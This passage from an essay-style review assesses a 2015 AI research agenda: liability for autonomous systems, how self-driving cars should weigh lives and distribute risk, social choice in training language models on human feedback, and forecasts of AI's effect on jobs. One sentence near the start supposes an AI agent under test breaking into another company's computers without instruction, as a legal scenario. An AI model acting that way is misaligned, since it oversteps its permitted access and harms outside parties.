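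Even the predictions of a legal gap were partly wrong. Asaro and Calo expected trouble because nobody could foresee what a learning machine would do. In the chatbot suits, the families argue almost the reverse, that the companies knew or should have known what their products were doing and sold them anyway. Nobody in these cases has needed a new theory of machine agency, because the plaintiffs rely on defect, failure to warn and negligence. Vladeck had set out these grounds for cars in 2014, and his essay has held up better than the more ambitious work.

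On balance, the agenda identified the right dispute but illustrated it with the wrong product. Research had some influence, chiefly through the British law commissions and the legal experts who advised the European Commission, but it is hard to connect the 2015 grant to any statute. The problem Asaro described in 2016 may still arise in a real case. When an AI agent under test breaks into another company's computers without anyone having told it to, the victim has been harmed by an unpredictable system that is not a legal person and may not be a product on the market either. European lawmakers cannot agree on whether this situation needs a new law.

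## How a self-driving car should weigh lives

Whoever is liable for a crash, engineers have to decide in advance what the car will do. In discussing machine ethics, Russell and colleagues asked how a vehicle should weigh a small chance of hurting someone against near-certain, costly property damage. They also asked whether national standards should settle such trade-offs, and how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should involve the public.

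The first question has a numerical answer if a regulator puts a price on a life. Suppose a car can avoid a small chance of killing a pedestrian only by scraping along a barrier, which will certainly do $20,000 of damage. At the US transport department's rough figure of $13 million per life, the scrape is worth it whenever the chance of a death is above 20,000 divided by 13 million, or about 1 in 650. Without a national standard to fix that threshold, each manufacturer picks its own.

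Most researchers who took up the subject worked on a different problem, in which somebody is certain to die and the car picks the victim. They borrowed it from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. She imagined a runaway tram whose driver can steer away from five people on one track and kill one person on another. Her example leaves out both property damage and small probabilities, the two quantities in the 2015 question.

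### What people told the researchers

Between June and November 2015, two psychologists and a computer scientist ran six online surveys of Americans, paying each participant 25 cents. In the first, with 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent in the second survey when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In these two surveys, people were roughly utilitarian, meaning they wanted the car to kill as few people as possible.

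Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to picture themselves in a self-driving car with a relative and to rate how likely they were to buy it. The median answer was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised casualties. A law could force every car to minimise casualties, but most participants opposed such a law, and their median willingness to buy fell from 59 without it to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology.

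They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of accidents. If that meant preventing 36,000 of 40,000 annual American road deaths, each month's delay in full adoption would mean 3,000 more deaths, surely far more than any rule about sacrificing passengers could prevent in a month. The evidence that buyers would stay away is weaker, because participants were rating a product that nobody sold, just after imagining it killing them. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and they ride in it without a published policy on whom it would sacrifice.

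*Science* published the surveys in June 2016 alongside a commentary, "Our driverless dilemma", by the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. The commentary came out of one of the 2015 grants, a $275,000 award led by the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, lists its main points. Manufacturers have poor incentives to be open about their choices, because any frank answer about whom the car protects will upset either its buyers or everyone else. Greene also expected people to think differently once cars became a coordinated system instead of separate vehicles, and he thought that neither ethical theory nor common sense was yet good enough to guide the programmers.

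A week later, news broke that a driver had died in Florida while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* notes the coincidence. The car had driven into the side of a lorry's trailer without braking. Its software had not recognised the trailer as an obstacle, so it had not weighed the driver's life against anyone else's.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, with colleagues, had by then put a much larger experiment online. The Moral Machine website shows visitors a car with failed brakes. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills a different group. Visitors judge 13 scenes per session. The scenes differ in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018)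 analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other features of the scene, young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Answers differed little by respondents' sex, income, education, politics or religion.

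Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for the young was much weaker
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some former French territories, where people leaned more strongly towards sparing women and the fit

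Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries favored executives over homeless people more strongly.

Cluster averages can hide differences between countries. The preference for pedestrians was about equally weak in all three clusters, yet *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a 2022 survey, found it much stronger in Japan than in the UK. The website's visitors were also self-selected, and the game gave them no option to treat the two groups equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, and most people took it for features such as sex and social status. Some of the Moral Machine's results therefore show how people rank strangers when forced to, which is poor evidence that they want cars to do any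 ranking.

### The German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group. The transport ministry (BMVI) published their 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

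Rule 7 comes close to answering the question from 2015. If a car cannot avoid all harm, its software must accept damage to property or animals where this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that following the rule could sometimes lead to injuries. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because it thought this was the rule that engineers could implement and that would do the most good in most cases. But the rule does not say how likely the injury has to be. Read literally, it lowers the threshold from 1 in 650 to zero, so the car should wreck itself to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise.

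Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It would therefore prohibit programming cars to favor the young, which was the most popular preference in the Moral Machine for one kind of person over another. Awad and colleagues warned that governments following the German example should prepare for a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

The commission had some reason to draw fine distinctions about how many lives a car should save. In 2006 the German constitutional court had struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. The commission thought that programming a car in advance was different. Nobody knows before the journey who the victim will be, so a general rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including that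 of the person it eventually harms. BMVI compares this to compulsory vaccination. But the commission declined to say that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people were already in danger and the car could only choose how many to save, and they asked for more research.

The commission also declined to write a formula for choosing between lives. According to rule 8, such choices depend too much on the particular situation, and nobody can code in advance the judgment a court uses when it forgives a driver afterwards. "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", said Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, in the Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

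Germany then made part of this binding. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when it must choose between kinds of damage. When the system must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles repeat that ban and add that a vehicle may not rank the lives of people outside it below those of people inside.

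The United States has nothing comparable. Its road safety regulator raised the ethical problem in 2016 and invited comments but did not say how it would solve it, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2017) pointed out. A revised policy in September 2017 left ethics off the list of subjects for companies to address. Britain's 2024 act sets a general level of safe driving and does not rank victims. Regulators in Europe have therefore set a standard for the easy parts, but none has said how to weigh a small risk to a person against a large repair bill.

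### Between the lorry and the cyclist

Engineers tend to consider all this irrelevant. One reason is that no published crash investigation describes a self-driving car that recognised two groups of people and chose which to hit. Real systems also lack the information needed to make such a choice. The Uber car in Tempe never identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, let alone estimated her age, whereas the Moral Machine's scenarios specified with certainty who everybody was and who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is unrealistic.

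A car can also usually brake. From 30 miles an hour on a dry road, it needs about 13 metres to stop once the brakes engage, and swerving uses tyre grip that it needs for braking. The Moral Machine had to assume brake failure to create its dilemma. Most people seem to agree with the engineers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 review of the debate, reports a survey in which people preferred an emergency stop in lane as the default, whether or not it produced the best outcome.

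These objections rule out the trolley problem as a design brief, but an ethical question remains. A car has to divide risk among the people on the road, even when no harm is certain. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made this their main point in a 2019 article, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the people inside and makes a collision deadlier for pedestrians. Nobody can identify which pedestrians died because of a bull bar, but the extra deaths appear in the statistics.

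Lane position works in the same way. Imagine a car passing between a lorry and a cyclist. If it touches the cyclist, suppose that the cyclist dies one time in five. If it touches the lorry, the car's passenger dies one time in 50. In the middle of the gap, it touches each of them 10 times in every 100 million passes. Moving 30 centimetres towards the lorry changes this to 4 contacts with cyclists and 25 with lorries, and moving 60 centimetres changes it to 2 and 80. All these figures are invented, but they give the following deaths per 100 million passes:

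| Position of the car | Cyclists | Passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 cm nearer the lorry | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 60 cm nearer the lorry | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A manufacturer that cared only about its passengers would keep to the middle or edge towards the cyclist. One that wanted the fewest deaths would choose 30 centimetres, although this more than doubles the passenger's risk. One that wanted cyclist and passenger to run the same risk would go a few centimetres further. The German rules do not settle which position is right. The commission's condition is that programming should lower everybody's risk equally, and 30 centimetres fails it when compared with the middle position, because the passenger's risk goes up. All three positions might make everybody safer than a clumsy human driver would, though by different amounts.

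Slowing down and waiting behind the cyclist would be safer still, but it would cause a delay. So the software also needs a rule for how much delay to accept for a given reduction in the risk of death. Human drivers make this trade-off every day without admitting it.

Research has moved in this direction. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, recommended handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk, and said that automated cars should help reduce the extra danger that cyclists and pedestrians already face. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp built such principles into software that scores each possible path by the risk it imposes on everyone nearby, and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. A regulator could check the result without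 reading code by counting injuries separately for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

The 2015 wording, which refers to a small probability of injury, fits this work much better than the experiments that made the subject famous. It is less clear that the subject became a real dispute. Germany and the EU legislated before anyone had been hurt by a car's choice of victim, and people who have sued over self-driving cars have alleged defects and misleading marketing. Nobody has sued because a car gave a lorry too much room and a cyclist too little, and such a claim would be very difficult to prove.

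### Combining moral judgments by vote

The work funded by another of the 2015 grants has lasted longer, partly because it was never tied to cars. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong received $200,000 to build moral judgment into AI. They planned to ask people what they would decide in hard cases, use machine learning to find the pattern in their answers, and then settle conflicts between moral considerations using social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

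Early results were modest. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the best program correctly predicted people's ratings of moral wrongness on a five-point scale 55 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing. That is a weak baseline, because a program that always guessed the most common rating would probably beat it too. Conitzer also saw a problem that better prediction would not solve. A machine built the same way a hundred years earlier would have been far more racist and sexist, and people a hundred years from now may think as badly of today's answers.

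The group next applied the method to kidney exchange. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney does not match, and an exchange program looks for swaps among such pairs. Often several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients. Rachel Freedman, with Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and others, asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and used the answers to break these ties. Bass Connections, a Duke research programme for students, lists the 2018 paper among the project's results on its page *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*. Also in 2018, another team, including Awad and Rahwan, fitted a model to the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine users and used their simulated votes to decide new dilemmas.

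Language models then became a much larger application of the theory. Developers commonly train them by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and rewarding the model for the kind of answer people prefer. People disagree, so the training must combine their preferences somehow. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers were combining preferences without noticing, and should deliberately choose whom to ask, in what form, and which rule to use to combine the replies. Stuart Russell, the first author of the 2015 agenda, was a co-author.

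The rule for combining people's rankings can change the winner even with five people. Suppose they rank three possible answers to a question about abortion. Answer A takes a side, B explains both sides, and C refuses to discuss it. Three people rank them A, B, C, and the other two B, C, A. By majority vote A wins, since three of the five prefer it to either rival. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, which nobody ranked first, A wins under both methods.

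Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when the data don't record how people differ, the usual training method in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count. Whether the chatbot takes sides on abortion can then depend on whether the answers being compared include a refusal. An answer that doesn't take sides may well be the better choice, as a compromise that nobody ranks last, but the developer should know that a voting rule chose it. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that in the worst case the usual methods can leave users on average far worse off than the best available model would. A method that pits answers against one another head to head has a much better guarantee. These worst-case results do not show how badly any actual chatbot serves its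 users.

Developers have also asked the public about the written principles they train models to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, kept the statements that both main opinion groups supported. About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public's document did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

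Little of the public's text went into a product. Anthropic used one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to train its Claude 3 models in 2024. OpenAI went further in August 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec. Where they differed, OpenAI made some changes to the spec but rejected others, including a proposal to let the models write political content tailored to particular audiences.

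In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long essay on the character and values it wants Claude to have. Its staff wrote the essay and took comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not put it to a public vote. Conitzer's worry about freezing today's morality is one reason for caution about such votes. OpenAI's refusal over political content is another, because a majority can ask for something harmful. Still, the companies decide whom to consult and which answers to accept, and no law requires them to consult anyone.

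## Which jobs AI would take, and in what order

Russell and colleagues began the economic half of their 2015 agenda by asking when, and in what order, machines would take over various occupations, and how this would affect pay in low-skilled, creative and information work. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* added narrower questions about which jobs could be automated after just one particular advance in AI, and how long workers displaced by earlier machines had taken to find new jobs.

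The 2015 grants funded little research on which jobs AI would take or in what order. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, planned his Washington summit for spring 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute, he wanted technologists, economists and officials to discuss AI and work more calmly than the news media did. Such a meeting can pass findings on to policymakers, but other people have to produce them. The best-known findings were already 16 months old when Russell and colleagues published their agenda, which cited them alongside the question.

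### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that a computer with enough data could do almost any task unless it ran into one of three obstacles. Robots were clumsy and easily confused by clutter. Programs could produce new things, but not reliably anything that people valued. Programs were also bad at reading, persuading and caring for people.

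Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations from descriptions of their tasks. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals got a 1, and surgeons, lawyers and fashion designers got a 0.

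They then needed a way to extend these judgments to every other occupation. The US Labor Department's O\*NET database rates occupations on hundreds of scales, and Frey and Osborne picked nine that matched their obstacles:

- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped or awkward spaces
- for creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- for social intelligence: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

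On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb ranks low, packing oranges quickly ranks medium and open-heart surgery ranks high.

A program called a classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings related to the labels. For any occupation, it computes a number *f* from the ratings and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*f*). An *f* of zero gives 50 per cent, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent. Frey and Osborne called occupations above 70 per cent "high risk". The classifier they chose can also account for interactions between ratings, such as dexterity mattering only in jobs that need little originality.

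To test the model, they trained it on half the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but no evidence that they were correct, because in 2013 there were no automated occupations to check them against.

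The classifier's results could also contradict the labels it was trained on. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 per cent probability of being automatable because their ratings resembled those of jobs labelled that way. More than two million Americans waited tables, so this reversal accounts for about one and a half percentage points of the final figure.

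The classifier covered 702 occupations with 138 million workers, and it put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. Jobs with lower pay and less educated workers tended to be at higher risk. Frey and Osborne expected automation to replace drivers, warehouse staff, clerks and factory workers first, then slow down before reaching jobs that need creative or social intelligence.

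"The Future of Employment" presented its figure as the share of jobs that could technically be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". It did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Wages, regulation and public resistance could all slow automation. Many headlines left these qualifications out.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

The main objection came from a study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) pointed out that people with the same job title do different tasks. Using a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, it found that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

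The figure can fall so far because workers in the same occupation do different tasks. Bookkeepers score 98 per cent in the Oxford study, so in an invented group of 100 bookkeepers, Frey and Osborne would count all 100 as high risk. If 85 of them also advise clients, train juniors or chase up missing invoices by telephone, and these tasks pull their individual scores below 70 per cent, the count drops to 15, although the technology is the same. In a follow-up the next year, the same economists isolated this effect for the United States and found that allowing for differences between workers in the same occupation cut the high-risk share from 38 per cent to 9.

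The estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off. A later OECD study of 32 countries, which beSpacific summarises, put 14 per cent of jobs above the 70 per cent cut-off and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would therefore have given 46 per cent, close to the figure that the task-based method was supposed to have refuted.

Arntz and her co-authors were right that a job is harder to automate than its title suggests. But they started from the Oxford scores, so they inherited the 2013 judgment of what is hard for machines. Economists argued for several years over how many jobs were at risk, but they largely agreed on which ones. Arntz and her co-authors also agreed with the Oxford study about who was most exposed. Their *A robot is coming for your job?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) reports that the least educated workers faced the greatest risk in every country.

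### What AI researchers expected

One of the small 2015 grants supported Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which asked the people building the technology. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied. They estimated the probability that machines would be able to do various things by various years, and Grace and colleagues combined the answers to estimate the date by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do each one.

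The researchers expected AI to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by 2026, to drive a lorry better than a person by 2027, to work in retail by 2031 and to perform surgery by 2053. They expected their own occupation to outlast the other three they considered by several decades.

Some of the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. One group estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 45 years. Another group answered nearly the same question about every *occupation*, and the answer was 122 years. That 77-year gap is a good reason not to rely on the distant dates. The nearer dates deserve more trust because the researchers could extrapolate from systems they knew.

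*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. They thought machines could already do 21.5 per cent of all paid tasks and would be able to do 40 per cent within five years. Nobody has agreed on how to count tasks, so nobody can say whether this prediction came true. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019, in which researchers moved several of their near-term predictions to earlier dates. Predictions about specific feats are the most useful, because they can be proved wrong.

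### The forecasts and what happened

The table compares both sets of predictions with what happened. The 2013 scores are probabilities that computers could take over a whole occupation, while the predicted dates are for particular abilities.

| Occupation | Risk score, Frey and Osborne | Even-chance date, Grace and colleagues | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry drivers | 0.79 | Driving a lorry: 2027 | A few driverless lorries carry freight on set American routes; people drive nearly all the others |
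| Cashiers | 0.97 | Retail sales: 2031 | Self-checkout is common, but American shops still employ around three million cashiers |
| Writers | 0.038 | School essay: 2026; bestseller: 2049 | Chatbots could write the essay by 2023 |
| Translators | 0.38 | Translating as well as a bilingual amateur: 2024 | Models got there on time for the major languages |
| Programmers | 0.48; application developers 0.042 | Simple Python programs: 2024 | Models managed these early and now write large parts of commercial software |
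| Mathematicians | 0.047 | Publishable research: 2059 | Models have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades |

The two occupations with the highest scores have changed the least, while machines have made striking progress in work that Frey and Osborne considered safe, including creative work. They thought the main obstacle to automating it was that nobody could state creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. That was probably true, but engineers avoided this obstacle by training models on enormous quantities of human writing, which didn't require anyone to state the values.

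"The Future of Employment" partly anticipated the automation of software development. It predicted that algorithms would learn from large databases of code and eventually improve on human programmers. But the paper's classifier could not use this prediction. It gave application developers a risk of automation of about 4 per cent because their work requires a good deal of originality.

They rightly doubted that engineers would fully solve robot perception and manipulation within a decade or two. These unsolved problems are much of the reason shops and kitchens still need people. For driving, they thought detailed maps and better sensors would get around the difficulty. This has worked for robotaxis in some cities but has taken much longer than they implied.

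### Exposure to language models

Once language models arrived, researchers needed new scores. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors measured exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. In their middle measure, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone would be enough and half if it would need extra software built around the model. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four need only a chatbot, four need extra software and two are not exposed, it scores (4 + 2)/10, or 60 per cent.

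Human raters gave writers 82.5 per cent on this measure and translators 82.4 per cent. Mathematicians reached 100 per cent on the broadest measure, which counts both kinds of task in full. Dishwashers and short-order cooks, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 77 and 94 per cent risk, had no exposed tasks. The order of the jobs has largely reversed, though the sizes of the old and new numbers aren't comparable, because a highly exposed job can still employ more people than before. The jobs rated at risk in 2013 were mostly badly paid and needed little education, whereas the new scores rise with pay and education.

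These were still guesses about what models could do. Newer indices are based on how people use models. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by occupational task, and separates those in which the model does the work from those in which it helps a person do it. Microsoft researchers built a similar index from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Each index is limited because it reflects only one company's customers.

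### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for American employers. The three Stanford economists followed the same firms month by month, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by their score on the Eloundou scale. They reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole.

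In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a revision of their paper with a simpler calculation and data up to June. They found that young people's employment had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 per cent a year earlier.

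The same did not happen to older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors see no sign of widespread job losses.

Employers hired fewer young people, but few lost jobs they already had. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere, and base pay hardly moved. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not appear in those where they mostly use it as a helper. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, since few other causes would produce this difference.

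### The case for other causes

Several other things happened at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Many firms also kept remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and adding one control at a time:

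| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All of these together | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how higher rates affected office work. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference to the gap.

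Education is the main alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and with all the controls the estimate is no longer statistically different from zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which of these is right.

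The timing partly supports the sceptics. Among young people, exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, while interest rates levelled off and then fell, and left exposed jobs well below their pre-pandemic position.

A bigger worry is that ADP's customers may not be typical. In the government's large American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points and could have been zero. In the ADP sample it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. Lower hiring of young people in exposed jobs looks real, and AI is probably one cause, but 19 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate for the whole country.

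### Evidence from elsewhere

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and customer support. The researchers compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Chatbot users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

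This study measures who actually used the tools, which the Stanford study does not. But it ends before AI agents became common at work, and comparing users with non-users would miss a fall in hiring that affected both. The two results are compatible, since people who already had jobs also did well in the American data.

The pattern in France resembles that in the United States. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ noticeably from that at other firms.

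The newest American work on graduates finds less of an effect. Some business leaders had warned that the class of 2026 would face exceptional unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. They found that recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. However, these figures count a graduate who settles for work in a café as employed, so they could miss much of what the payroll data show.

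*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, found harm to pay but none to employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on actual AI use. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, with the worst effects on low earners and none on high earners. If this result held up, it would partly support the old worry about less skilled workers. But the paper's 24.3 per cent figure for service workers is hard to attribute to chatbots. Low-paid service workers had unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

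There is little direct evidence of layoffs caused by AI, partly because employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or to keep quiet about its role. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. Of 1,250 American workers, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited it with a promotion. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. The same share of the whole workforce would be around five million people since 2023, a small part of total layoffs and dismissals in the United States, which number roughly 20 million every year. People cannot always tell why they lost a job, and those whose job applications were unsuccessful have no job loss to report.

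Patchy use of AI helps to explain why its effects are still small. In November 2026 Gallup reported that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Census Bureau figures published by Fortune in December showed that about a quarter of businesses used AI, including over 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Most people in an occupation rated as highly exposed to AI can still be working much as they did before.

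### Subject, order and timing

The subject became a real dispute. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts. Dockworkers on the American east coast stopped work in October 2024 and later secured restrictions on automated equipment. Both unions understood what was at stake without a research agenda, and by 2026 jobs had become an election issue as well. This was one of the easier subjects to pick, however, because people have fought over machines and work since the Industrial Revolution.

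Russell and colleagues deserve more credit for asking about the order of jobs and for naming creative and information workers, when much of the public discussion was about factories and lorries. The research they relied on got the order badly wrong. So far AI has most affected people who work with text and code, especially the young. Frey and Osborne did better on some office jobs. They gave telemarketers and data entry clerks a risk of 99 per cent, and both jobs are highly exposed to current models. But they also advised workers to acquire creative and social skills, and the advice about creative skills has aged poorly.

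The clearest effect so far varies by age and experience within an occupation, so even a correct list of occupations would have missed it. The effect comes through jobs that employers never advertise, and the longer survey's question about how quickly displaced workers find new jobs does not cover a 23-year-old who was never hired. Nobody in 2015 asked how people would become experienced accountants or programmers if firms stopped hiring inexperienced ones.

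Governments used this research. In December 2016 the White House published a report on automation that quoted both the 47 per cent and the 9 per cent estimates, and estimated that driverless vehicles threatened between 2.2 and 3.1 million American jobs. This clearly pointed officials towards drivers as the workers to prepare for. Ten years later most of those drivers are still working, and junior programmers have had more reason to worry about their jobs.

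The accuracy of timing forecasts varied with the kind of work. Researchers looking eight to ten years ahead were right to within about three years for translation and school essays. They were too optimistic about physical skills, expecting a robot that could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, when none existed. They were much too pessimistic about mathematics, expecting AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard American university contest, in 2050. Models passed the top human scores on past papers in 2025. The longer survey raised the question of how far ahead anyone could predict the automation of an industry. Judging by these cases, people can sometimes foresee an ability ten years ahead, but nobody has yet shown that they can foresee its effect on employment.

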